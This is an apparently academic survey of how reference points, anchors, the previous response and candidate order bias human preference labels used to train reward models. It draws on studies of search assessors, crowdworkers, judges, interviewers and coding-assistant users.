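X wins 66% of its comparisons on average and Y wins 68%, so Y gets the higher score. This ranking is wrong, even though most raters chose correctly in every pair. The error can happen only if certain pairs tend to be judged from certain reference points, for example because a platform serves its tasks in a fixed order. If reference points are spread across the pairs at random, X gets the higher score.

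Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers and workers. Blow and Crawford prove that a reference-dependent model can fit any pattern of demand unless the data allow reference points to be predicted precisely. They add that sensitivity must also be constant, meaning that moving the reference point doesn't alter preferences as long as the same things still count as gains and losses. The straight-line function used here meets that condition, but a function with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 doesn't.

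In Blow and Crawford's account of research on New York cabdrivers, Henry Farber estimated the drivers' reference points, their daily earnings targets, from their behaviour and got unstable results. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng instead predicted the targets from averages in the data, which gave a usable model. A labelling platform could do something similar by recording what each rater saw before each judgment, but it would still have to guess which of those things the rater used as a standard.

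Even a complete record can't show which influences on a rater count as mistakes. Deciding that takes an assumption from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a goal and a method of pursuing it, and show that observation can't determine the division. A person who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like one who has the opposite goal and is perfectly bad at pursuing it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't rule out the second, because the two are about equally simple. For A and B, somebody must decide that the previous response shouldn't matter. That decision is easy, but it is harder when the influence is a rater's expectation of what a chatbot should be able to do.

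Outside information can also come from an experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who learn by trial which of several options tends to succeed. A user who misreads outcomes at a fixed rate chooses as an accurate user would in a world with different odds, so an observer can't detect the bias from choices alone. Forcing an option to fail repeatedly exposes a user with confirmation bias, who explains the failures away, but may not expose one whose misreading is fixed. Raters don't learn from repeated outcomes like this, but a platform can still intervene by assigning the previous response at random and checking whether the verdict on the same pair changes.

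*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that pairwise comparisons can't separately identify the average and the spread of a response's reward, but that absolute judgments of whether the response passes each of two thresholds can. However, these are judgments of one response at a time, which a moving reference point affects most.

### Why more raters don't remove the shift

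Differences between raters' reference points don't always average out, even across thousands of raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains when they don't. The paper hypothesises that stressful annotation work may lead raters to favour emotionally validating responses. It proposes a way to audit for this but has no data from raters. Its arithmetic, however, applies to any influence on a label, including a shifting reference point.

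Let $p_0$ be the chance that raters prefer one response under normal conditions. In a fraction $f$ of the labels, something changes that chance by $\delta$. The overall rate is then

$$\bar p=(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta.$$

Adding raters doesn't reduce this bias. If the shift raises a response's chance of winning by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the comparisons, a response that should win 50% of the time wins 53%. With 100 labels, the random error has a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is enough to hide the shift. With 10,000 labels, the standard deviation falls to half a point, but the estimate is still centered on 53%.

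Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that this happens even if every rater works independently. The shifts only need to have a common direction, so that their average isn't zero. Correlation between raters makes the estimate less certain but leaves the average shift at 3 points. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group (an invented figure, since nobody has measured it), they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

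In the Bradley-Terry formula, a shift of three points raises the difference in reward by about 0.12. Ideal training would then multiply the odds of producing the favoured response rather than the other by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the training penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, this small shift multiplies the odds by 3.3. Actual training won't reach the ideal, but it pushes the odds in the same direction on every prompt where the shift recurs.

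Raters' reference points could easily move together. Raters on one project read the same guidelines, and a new model version that writes better answers raises everyone's standard in the same week. Responses that raters approved before the update would then have better labels than equally good ones they judged afterwards.

Because of loss aversion, even random variation in the reference point does not cancel out. Suppose the reference point for our response of quality 0.5 is 0 for half the raters and 1 for the other half. The average reference point is 0.5, and a rater with exactly that reference point would approve half the time. But the first group approves 62% of the time and the second 25%, so the overall approval rate is about 43%. Without loss aversion ($\lambda = 1$), it would be 50%.

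### Do raters punish a flaw more than they reward an equal merit?

We found no study that measures this directly in people who judge model responses. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, say that loss aversion "may manifest in preferences", but they test their method on simulated biased labels and don't measure loss aversion in raters.

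Existing rating forms weren't designed to answer the question. For *REPA* (2025), a dataset of Russian chatbot responses, raters chose which of two chatbots did better on each type of error, and a chatbot counted as performing poorly if it made even one. The form has no matching list of merits. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues asked raters how happy they would be with each response, on a scale from 1 to 5. This seems closer to measuring gains and losses, but we can't tell which scores were gains and which were losses without knowing what the raters expected.

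Some evidence comes from research on search, a related field. In data from 1,840 search sessions, Liu and Han found that users' satisfaction was related to gains and losses relative to reference points (*Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction*). Chen, Liu and Sakai used the same idea to build a method for scoring search engines (*A Reference-Dependent Model for Web Search Evaluation*). This work supports reference dependence in judgments of information, but a link with both gains and losses doesn't establish that losses weigh more.

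Research on shopping comes closest to the case of accuracy and warmth. In *Reference dependence, loss aversion and brand choice*, Hardie, Johnson and Fader fitted a model with several attributes, each with its own reference point, to supermarket scanner data. They report that it predicted purchases better than a standard model and showed significant loss aversion. In *Looking for loss aversion in scanner panel data*, Bell and Lattin then found that much of the apparent loss aversion in such data came from differences between shoppers. Once they allowed some people to be more sensitive to price than others, the estimates of loss aversion fell and often stopped being significant. Raters could produce the same illusion. If strict raters both expect more and react more strongly to quality, they will supply most of the losses, and losses will seem to matter more than gains even though no individual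 rater treats the two differently.

An experiment on raters would have to avoid that, and also the problem of deciding when a flaw and a merit are equal. One way is to use the same difference in both directions. Write two versions of the carpet answer, identical except that one includes the warning about hot water. Before rating one of them, each rater reads an answer to a similar question, say about wine on a sofa, which either includes such a warning or doesn't. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

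| Version rated | After an answer without a warning | After an answer with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Without the warning | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The version with the warning scores 0.2 higher when the warning counts as a gain, and the version without it scores 0.4 lower when the missing warning counts as a loss. The ratio of the loss to the gain, 2, is an estimate of $\lambda$. Each difference is between two scores for the same text, so the ordinary value of the warning cancels out, including any real harm from leaving it out.

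Every rater should see all four combinations, with different questions, so that strict raters don't supply most of the losses. The responses should be of middling quality, because a response that already gets a 5 has no room for a gain. The gain and the loss should be reported separately, because their ratio becomes erratic when the gain is close to zero. Assimilation, in which raters drift towards the previous score, is the hardest thing to rule out. A drift of 0.1 would shrink the gain from 0.2 to 0.1 and the loss from 0.4 to 0.3, raising the ratio from 2 to 3. Telling some raters what standard to expect, without showing them an earlier answer, would help to separate assimilation from loss aversion.

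Quinn and Cockburn (2020), in *Loss Aversion and Preferences in Interaction*, studied a related question about interfaces that offer suggestions or correct what a user types, sometimes wrongly. A second test for raters could use pairs of responses that tie under neutral conditions, one more accurate and the other warmer, and vary only what comes before each pair. If raters prefer the response that resembles the previous one, but the four-way ratings show a ratio near 1, familiarity would explain the preference better than loss aversion.

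## Do anchors and the previous response change a rating?

The calculations above assumed that the previous response can set a rater's reference point. In experiments and field data, an earlier item does change the judgment of the next one, usually by a small amount, but the direction varies. Ratings of web pages and translations mostly move towards the previous rating, while votes on job candidates and asylum seekers move away from the previous vote.

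Most of this evidence comes from people who judged search results, labelled sentences or decided on loans and interviews. One small experiment used chatbot output, but none of the studies below collected preference labels.

### The same web page after a good one and after a bad one

Search companies employ assessors to judge how well a web page answers a query. An assessor usually judges several pages for the same query in a row, much as a rater works through a batch of responses. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) tested whether one page affects the label an assessor gives the next.

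They took 400 queries from the training data of Microsoft's Bing search engine and picked three pages at random for each, one as the target and two as anchors. They hired 220 professional assessors in three separate groups, with the same guidelines and the same three labels (Bad, Good and Perfect). One group of 81 judged only the targets. In each of the other two groups, assessors judged an anchor first and then the target, with a different anchor for each group. Three assessors judged each page, and the majority decided its label.

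All the groups judged the same targets, so differences in the pages can't explain differences in the labels. After a page that assessors had labelled Good, the most likely label for the target was Good, and after a Perfect page it was Perfect. But after a Bad page, assessors gave the target fewer Bad labels than people who had seen no anchor did. The differences were statistically significant for all three kinds of anchor and clearest for Good.

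The design's weakness is that the same people labelled the anchor and the target, and Shokouhi and colleagues sorted the cases by the anchor's label. Assessors who use Good freely will tend to label both pages Good, even if the first page doesn't influence them. The comparison group controls for the quality of the pages but not for this habit, which may explain some of the movement towards Good and Perfect. The habit can't explain the result for Bad anchors, because strict assessors would have given the targets more Bad labels, not fewer.

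### Why a run of good pages can have the opposite effect

Two years earlier, Scholer and colleagues had found a contrast effect in the same kind of work. Assessors gave later pages lower labels after seeing many highly relevant pages at the start of a query, and higher labels after starting with poor ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) and *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) report a similar dependence on earlier items in language models that judge relevance.

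Shokouhi and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible because the anchors differ. A long run of good pages changes what an assessor expects from the whole set, so an average page disappoints. A single good page is not enough to change that expectation, but it can lead the assessor to expect something similar next.

Assimilation towards the last score and contrast with the session's average can both affect the same rating. Suppose a response deserves a 3 on a five-point scale. The rater moves a tenth of the way from 3 towards the last score, and also moves away from the session's average by three tenths of its distance from 3 (the fractions are invented). If the session's average is 3, a preceding 5 raises the rating to 3.2. If the average is 4.5, the preceding 5 still adds 0.2, but the high average subtracts 0.45, so the rating falls to 2.75. An analyst would therefore see assimilation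 when looking only at the last score, but contrast when looking only at the session's average.

The session's average behaves like a reference point based on expectations. The pull towards the last score is a different mechanism, so measuring only the total effect can hide reference dependence. This explanation doesn't account for the effect of a single Bad page, which should have pulled the next label towards Bad but pushed it away.

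### Separating a sequence effect from similar neighbours

Neighbouring labels can also resemble each other for an innocent reason. If a batch happens to put good translations side by side, a rater with no memory at all will still give high scores in clusters. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, had to rule this out in existing datasets, where nobody had judged the items in isolation. They used a regression:

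$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1\,y_{t-1}+\beta_2\,g_t+\text{noise}.$$

Here $y_t$ is a worker's label for the current item, $y_{t-1}$ is the same worker's label for the previous item, and $g_t$ is an expert's label for the current item. The expert's label accounts for the item's quality, so $\beta_1$ measures only what the previous label adds to the prediction.

Suppose two translations both deserve 60 out of 100, but one follows a translation that scored 90 and the other follows one that scored 30. If a worker ignores the order, $\beta_1$ is zero and both translations get the same score on average. If $\beta_1$ is 0.03, the translation that follows the 90 gets 1.8 points more on average than the one that follows the 30.

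A positive $\beta_1$ suggests assimilation, while a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due. Workers' habits could also make $\beta_1$ positive, because a generous worker gives high scores to consecutive items. Mathur and colleagues therefore controlled for how often each worker answered "true" in the yes-or-no tasks, and put each worker's translation scores on a common scale.

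The direction of the previous answer's effect depended on the task. In one dataset, workers read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first. In another, they judged which of two events happened first. Excluding workers who gave the same answer to everything, $\beta_1$, the change in log odds, was −0.19 for the sentences and −0.51 for the events. A worker who would choose "true" half the time after a "false" would choose it about 45% of the time after a "true" in the sentence task and about 37% in the event task.

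For translations, which workers scored on a slider from 0 to 100, $\beta_1$ was only 0.03 among good workers, compared with 0.19 among workers whom quality checks had rejected. Good workers' dependence on the previous score fell over a batch of 100, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still learning how to use the scale at the start. In a fourth dataset, where workers rated the emotions in news headlines, good workers showed no significant effect.

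The figure of 0.03 is probably too low. No expert had scored the translations, so Mathur and colleagues measured quality by the average score of at least 15 workers. These workers all saw the translations in the same order. If a strong translation raised everyone's score for the next one, the average rose too, and the regression counted part of the sequence effect as quality.

The fixed order also meant that adding raters couldn't remove the bias. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, though some of that gap may be chance differences in quality, which this comparison didn't control for. Mathur and colleagues conclude that the bias should cancel out when developers compare whole translation systems, whose outputs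 appeared in random order, but that it remains in the scores of individual translations. A reward model learns from individual responses, so it would be exposed to this bias.

### Standards that drift during a session

A rater's standard can also change gradually over a batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 American crowdworkers, who each classified up to 50 tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. Although the tweets were in random order, the share labelled hateful declined steadily. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language".

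Beck and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that workers got tired or bored. Habituation would produce the same slope. After forty abusive tweets, the next one may seem mild because the worker's reference point has moved, as Scholer and colleagues described. We can't separate the two explanations with this data, because every worker who judged a given batch saw it in the same order. The effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and screen layout.

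Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people rate texts from fully objective to fully subjective. One annotator felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but it matches the contrast that Scholer and colleagues measured.

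### Judges, loan officers and interviewers

Professionals who make important decisions in sequence also show the effect, though raters might be unusually easy to influence because their work is tedious and little depends on any one label. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2015) studied three groups of such professionals.

The first was 357 American immigration judges, who decide whether to grant asylum. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges take them in the order they arrive. The second was a group of loan officers in India, who reviewed six old loan applications in random order as part of an experiment. Chicago Booth Review's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* reports that there were 188 of them, with an average of ten years' banking experience. The third was baseball umpires, who call a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone and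 the batter doesn't swing. Cameras record where each pitch went, so the correct call is known.

In all three groups, a positive decision made another one less likely:

| Decision | Change after a positive decision | Where the change was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Granting asylum | −0.5 percentage points | −3.3 for similar cases on the same day, leaving out the most extreme judges |
| Approving a loan, with the same pay for every approval | −8 points | −23 among officers with middling approval rates |
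| Calling a strike | −0.9 points | −3.5 for pitches close to the edge of the zone |

After two grants in a row, asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant the next application than after two denials. Judges grant about 30% of applications, so this is a large change for an applicant whose place in the queue is due to chance. The effect was stronger when two applicants in a row had the same nationality. It almost vanished for umpires when the pitch was obvious (−0.2 points), and it also vanished for loan officers whose pay depended on approving good loans and rejecting bad ones.

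These results suggest that labels are most likely to be biased when the responses are close in quality, the tasks resemble each other and the pay doesn't depend on accuracy. Much rating work meets these conditions, but none of the decisions studied was about text quality.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the gambler's fallacy rather than to a shifting reference point. A judge who has just granted asylum may expect the next case to be weaker because two strong cases in a row seem unlikely. To test for contrast, they compared previous cases that had the same decision but differed in quality. With contrast, a loan application should look worse after an outstanding one than after a barely acceptable one, even though the officer approved both earlier applications. They found no such effect for loans or asylum, but in the 2016 version of the paper they say they can't completely rule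 out contrast.

Interviews give better evidence. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 at a consulting company. Both organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random. Each candidate also had two assessments from other people, who had seen different candidates before. Radbruch and Schiprowski used those to measure the candidate's quality.

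Candidates did worse when the person before them was better. For the grant, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous candidate's quality hurt a candidate about 25% as much as an equal drop in their own quality. At the company, it hurt about 45% as much. A candidate who followed a "yes" vote was about 15% less likely to get one for the grant (roughly 6 percentage points, since 37% of votes were "yes") and 40% less likely at the company (roughly 12 points, since 30% were). The effect appeared at the company even though its interviewers had professional training and interviewed regularly.

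A reference point explains several details better than a belief about streaks does. The previous candidate mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate in the sequence, and more when the two were of the same gender or had studied similar subjects. The effect was weaker when breaks between interviews were longer. It was stronger within one quality than across qualities, so a brilliant analyst lowered the next candidate's score for analysis more than for teamwork. The accuracy-and-warmth example in the previous section assumed a separate reference point for each attribute in this way.

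Radbruch and Schiprowski think that interviewers compare each candidate with similar ones who come to mind, and that the most recent candidate comes to mind most easily. Judging candidates by such comparisons is reference dependence, but it doesn't require loss aversion.

The interviews also complicate the explanation that Shokouhi and colleagues offered for search results. They proposed that one item attracts the next rating and only a long run repels it, but in the interviews the single previous candidate repelled it most. The answer format doesn't determine the direction either. Mathur and colleagues found contrast in yes-or-no answers and assimilation on a slider, but the grant's interviewers showed contrast on a ten-point scale. To correct for the previous response, a developer would therefore have to measure the direction of its effect on their own task.

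### A number on the screen

Some rating forms show a number before the rater answers, such as the score of an example response. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2020) tested how this affects ratings of chatbot output. They trained three dialogue systems on Reddit conversations and asked 77 crowdworkers to rate the replies for readability and coherence, meaning how well a reply stayed on topic. The workers could choose their own numbers, but only some saw a standard for comparison with a value of 100.

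Among the 40 workers who rated both qualities on one screen, the anchor raised the average readability score from 65.0 to 83.1 and the average coherence score from 52.9 to 62.7. Workers who rated one quality per screen showed a similar pattern. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, because the anchor also had a large effect on workers who took longer than average. Among those who rated both qualities together, the slower workers gave an average score of 39.7 without the anchor and 72.4 with it.

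An effect of 18 points is much larger than the drift in the translation scores, but it may not mean that workers thought the replies were better. When people can choose any number, a standard worth 100 sets the scale. A worker who would have rated a decent reply 60 may rate it 80 after learning that the standard is 100, just as the same temperature has a higher number in Fahrenheit than in Celsius.

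If the anchor raises every score equally, its effect cancels out when a developer turns two scores from the same rater into a preference pair. But the effect remains if the developer counts every score above 70 as approval, or combines scores from raters who saw the anchor with scores from raters who didn't. If the anchor raises some scores more than others, even the ranking can change, and the developer can't tell from average scores whether that happened.

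Earlier research found that raters agree more when they are given a standard with an assigned value, and counted this as an improvement. Santhanam and Shaikh also warn that raters could agree more because the same number pulls all their ratings in the same direction. Higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that an anchored form gives better labels.

### Checking an answer that the AI has already given

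A form can also fill in the answer, which saves time because the worker only has to confirm or correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this practice with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, along with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had written the suggestions so that they could control where the errors were.

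The researchers expected first impressions to matter. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. The difference had no meaningful effect on how well workers judged the remaining seven. Apparently, three suggestions were not enough to change how much workers trusted the rest. This counts against the idea that the first few items set a lasting standard, at least for questions that have a correct answer.

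The amount of work did matter. Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong rejected fewer suggestions than workers who only had to mark it. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was hardly different. Approvals could rise in the same way if a form asks for a written explanation after a thumbs-down but not after a thumbs-up, because approving then takes less work.

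Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the experimenters changed. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Unlike the pay schemes for loan officers, a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, but it was only £0.75 and most workers could expect not to get it.

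Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Every worker saw a suggestion, and no comparison group had to find the figures unaided. The experiment therefore can't show whether, or how strongly, a wrong suggestion draws people towards it, because they might have made the same mistake alone. It does measure what makes people more or less willing to reject an AI's answer.

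### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a conversation

A user who clicks on a thumb in a chat has usually just read several other responses from the same model. The closest evidence in this section is again about search. Shokouhi and colleagues also analysed six weeks of Bing logs, using the time people spent on a page as a sign of whether it satisfied them. They counted visits of 15 seconds or less as failures and visits of 30 seconds or more as successes, and excluded those in between. The second page a person opened was a failure 44% of the time when the first was a failure, compared with 18% when the first was a success.

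Much of this gap probably comes from the search results rather than psychology, because a query that returns one bad page tends to return others. To control for this, Shokouhi and colleagues compared the time people spent on the same page for the same query when they opened it first and when they opened it second. The times still differed significantly. Some of that difference could come from impatient people, who leave every page quickly, and the logs don't show who was impatient.

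Both problems are worse in conversations. A model that misunderstands the first question often gives a poor second answer for the same reason, and a user annoyed by the first answer may ask the second question differently. Most users also never click a rating, and a bad experience may prompt those who do. A string of thumbs-down clicks could therefore reflect bad responses, a strict user, or a good response rated harshly because of the one before it.

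The regression that Mathur and colleagues used would help only if independent raters scored the quality of each response. Those raters would need to see enough of the conversation to understand the response, but then the earlier responses could influence them too. A developer could avoid this problem with an experiment that randomly varies the quality of an answer early in a test conversation, then changes the subject and gives every user the same second answer. Any difference in approval of the second answer would come from the first one.

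Preference labels are partly protected from a shifting standard, but not from the gambler's fallacy. A rater who has picked the left-hand response four times in a row may feel that the right-hand one is due, whatever the two responses contain.

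## Does the order of the candidates decide which one wins?

Order seems to matter only a little when raters read two model responses and judge them carefully, but it can matter a great deal in other settings. On one platform, programmers who could accept either of two code suggestions took the first one 86% of the time.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. A rater's explanation of a choice therefore can't rule out an effect of order.

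### An order term for the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a response the same chance of winning wherever it appears. In 1977, the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended it to include order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version that adds a constant to the difference in scores. Write $\Delta$ for $r_A-r_B$ and $d$ for the advantage of the favoured position. Then

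$$P(A \succ B)=\begin{cases}\sigma(\Delta+d) & \text{if A is in the favoured position,}\\ \sigma(\Delta-d) & \text{if B is.}\end{cases}$$

If the responses are equally good, the one in the favoured position wins with probability $\sigma(d)$, which is 52.5% when $d$ is 0.10 and 73% when $d$ is 1.

Order has less influence when one response is much better than the other. With $d$ at 1, swapping two equal responses changes A's chance of winning from 73% to 27%. If A is better by 4, the same swap changes it only from 99% to 95%. A dataset full of such lopsided pairs can therefore show almost no order effect even if its raters clearly favor one position.

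### How far raters lean

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. They scored each response separately and then said which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. Their combined preference was for response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and for response 1 in 36.5%. In the other 22%, the annotators disagreed and their average rounded to zero.

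If the responses are equally good and there are no ties, a difference of 5.1 percentage points means that $d$ is about 0.10, because $\sigma(0.10)-\sigma(-0.10)$ is about 0.05. Leaving out the 22% raises the estimate to 0.13. The estimate would also be higher if most pairs were unequal. For example, if one response were always better by 2, $d$ would have to be 0.24 to produce the same 5.1 points.

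All of these estimates hold only if order caused the difference, but Wang and colleagues warn that stronger models may have supplied response 2 more often. Response 2 also scored higher on the separate helpfulness ratings in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for response 1. This would be expected if the second responses were better, but the same annotators made both kinds of judgment, so a habit of favouring the second response could have affected both.

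More labels of the same kind might not show whether order affects the choices. If one group of models always supplied response 1 and another always supplied response 2, adding $d$ to every score in the second group would predict exactly the same choices as an order effect. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, reports a similar problem. Its human annotators usually saw the correct answer second, so their choices partly reflect correctness.

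Swapping the responses avoids this problem. *PARIKSHA* (2024), by Watts, Gumma and colleagues, had workers in India compare answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, with the option to declare a tie. Every model appeared equally often as response A and response B, and 10% of the pairs appeared again with A and B swapped. The verdict stayed the same for over 90% of the repeated pairs on average, and the workers showed no particular preference for A or B.

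This is the best evidence that order matters little, but the study's design may have hidden some of the effect. Each verdict was the majority vote of three workers, which can hide one worker's inconsistency. Workers could also call a tie when two answers were close, instead of picking one. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones with little training in these languages, so many of the comparisons were probably easy.

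In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had each of 75 crowdworkers judge 15 pairs of answers in both orders, with no ties allowed. On average, a worker chose the answer in the same position both times for 20% of the pairs.

That figure alone doesn't establish a substantial bias, because a worker who chose at random would pick the first position twice for about 25% of pairs and the second position twice for another 25%. The lean is the difference between the two shares. Koo and colleagues report only the larger share, so the lean could be anywhere from zero to 20 points, which for equal responses puts $d$ between 0 and about 0.4. (*PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives both shares for AI judges, 15.0% for the first position and 4.2% for the second, a lean of 10.8 points.) Workers may also have remembered their first verdict when the pair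 returned, which would make them look more consistent.

People also choose between two AI-written texts when they judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates in which two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in every debate about two of the four stories and second in every debate about the other two. The design therefore can't separate an advantage for the first speaker from differences in how hard the stories were.

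### Why programmers took the first suggestion

The 86% figure comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Each acceptance counts as a vote, and the platform collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The order was random, so the result can't be due to better models appearing on top more often.

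If the two completions were always equally good, 86% would mean that $d$ is about 1.8. If they differed in quality, $d$ would have to be higher, because users would sometimes have chosen the bottom completion because it was better.

Tab, which accepts the top completion, is the easier key to press, and in ordinary coding tools it accepts the only suggestion. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed it automatically, because they took a median of 6 seconds to do so. But 6 seconds may be just enough time to read one completion and decide that it will do. Users who chose the bottom completion took 9 seconds. They took longer when the two completions were similar, as people do when they compare, but users who chose the top one showed no such trend.

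Users may also have expected the best suggestion to come first. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an earlier study of programmers using an AI coding assistant, observed that participants believed the tool ranked its suggestions and put the one closest to what they wanted at the top.

What people accept in an editor is therefore a poor guide to what paid raters choose after reading both responses. It is a better guide to the feedback companies collect from product users, who want to get on with their work and don't have to read the alternative.

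### What random order achieves

If the order isn't random, a model that always appears in the favoured position gets $d$ added to its score. Random order removes this advantage. Each response is in the favoured position half the time, so A's chance of winning is

$$\bar P(A \succ B)=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\Delta+d)+\sigma(\Delta-d)\big].$$

For equal responses this is exactly 50%, however large $d$ is. But when one response is better, random order makes the difference look smaller than it is. The table shows this effect for a true difference of 1.

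| $d$ | Better response wins in the favoured position | Better response wins in the other position | Better response wins with random order | Difference a Bradley-Terry model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 75% | 71% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 1.82 | 94% | 31% | 62% | 0.51 |

Randomizing the order solves the problem almost completely when the order effect is as small as in HelpSteer2-Preference. When the effect is as large as in Copilot Arena, the better response still comes out ahead, but about half of the difference between the two responses disappears. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same "compression toward 0.5" in AI judges that see every pair in both orders.

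Large differences shrink proportionally less than small ones, so a developer can't correct for this by stretching all the scores by the same factor. Suppose X is better than Y by 1 and Y is better than Z by 1, with $d$ at 1.82. The X–Y and Y–Z labels each imply a difference of 0.51, for a total of 1.02, but the labels that compare X with Z directly imply 1.16. Cai and colleagues show more generally that after averaging over both orders, one Bradley-Terry score per response usually no longer fits the choices.

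A strong order effect also makes labels less informative. When two responses are nearly equal and $d$ is 1.82, a developer who randomises the order but doesn't record it needs about four times as many labels to tell which is better as they would if raters ignored order. Recording the order and estimating $d$ along with the scores reduces this to about twice as many and restores the full differences between scores.

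Estimating $d$ adds only one number to the model. Chi and colleagues ranked models with a regression in which each vote records whether the top completion won. Their formula has no constant term, which would have been the order term.

The data must also separate $d$ from quality. Showing some pairs in both orders is the simplest way to do this, but Cai and colleagues prove that it isn't always necessary. Suppose A always appears before B, B before C, and A before C. The A–B and B–C comparisons together contain the order term twice, while the A–C comparison contains it once. If the order effect is the same for every pair, the difference between the two totals is $d$.

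### Three or more candidates

Some developers ask raters to rank several responses at once, because one ranking yields many pairs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to three candidates gives each a chance of coming first in proportion to $e^{r}$:

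$$P(A \mid A,B,C)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}.$$

Adding C makes A and B each less likely to be chosen but leaves the ratio of their probabilities at $e^{r_A-r_B}$. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several ways people violate it, which research on consumer choice found in the 1980s and 1990s.

In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when people also see a clearly worse version of it. Of the two answers to the carpet question, A has the warning about hot water, and B is friendlier but lacks the warning. Raters could also be shown a third answer, C, with the same warning as A but muddled instructions. A is clearly better than C, while B is better than C in some ways and worse in others. If the effect carries over to these ratings, adding C will lead some raters who would have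 put B above A to put A first.

In the compromise effect, people shift towards the middle option when they see two extremes. A rater might prefer a one-line answer to a paragraph when those are the only choices, but prefer the paragraph once a full page is also offered.

The similarity effect works against options that resemble each other. Suppose half of raters prefer A and half prefer B, and C is almost a copy of A. B keeps half of the first places, while A and C get a quarter each. A model fitted to these first places gives B a score 0.69 higher than A's, although raters were evenly split between the two. Full rankings avoid this error, because raters who like A's style put both A and C above B, so A and B stay even. The attraction effect can still distort full rankings, because it changes how A compares with B.

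Zhang and colleagues represent these effects by letting a candidate's score depend on the set it appears in:

$$u_A(S)=v_A+\sum_{k}v_A(k)+\sum_{k,l}v_A(k,l)+\dots$$

Here $v_A$ is A's own value, $v_A(k)$ is what another candidate $k$ adds to it, and $v_A(k,l)$ is what two others add jointly. The attraction effect makes $v_A(k)$ positive, and the similarity effect makes it negative. The compromise effect requires both extremes to be present, so it appears in $v_A(k,l)$. In an invented example where C adds 0.3 to A's score and nothing to B's, raters who were evenly split between A and B without C would put A above B 57% of the time with C present.

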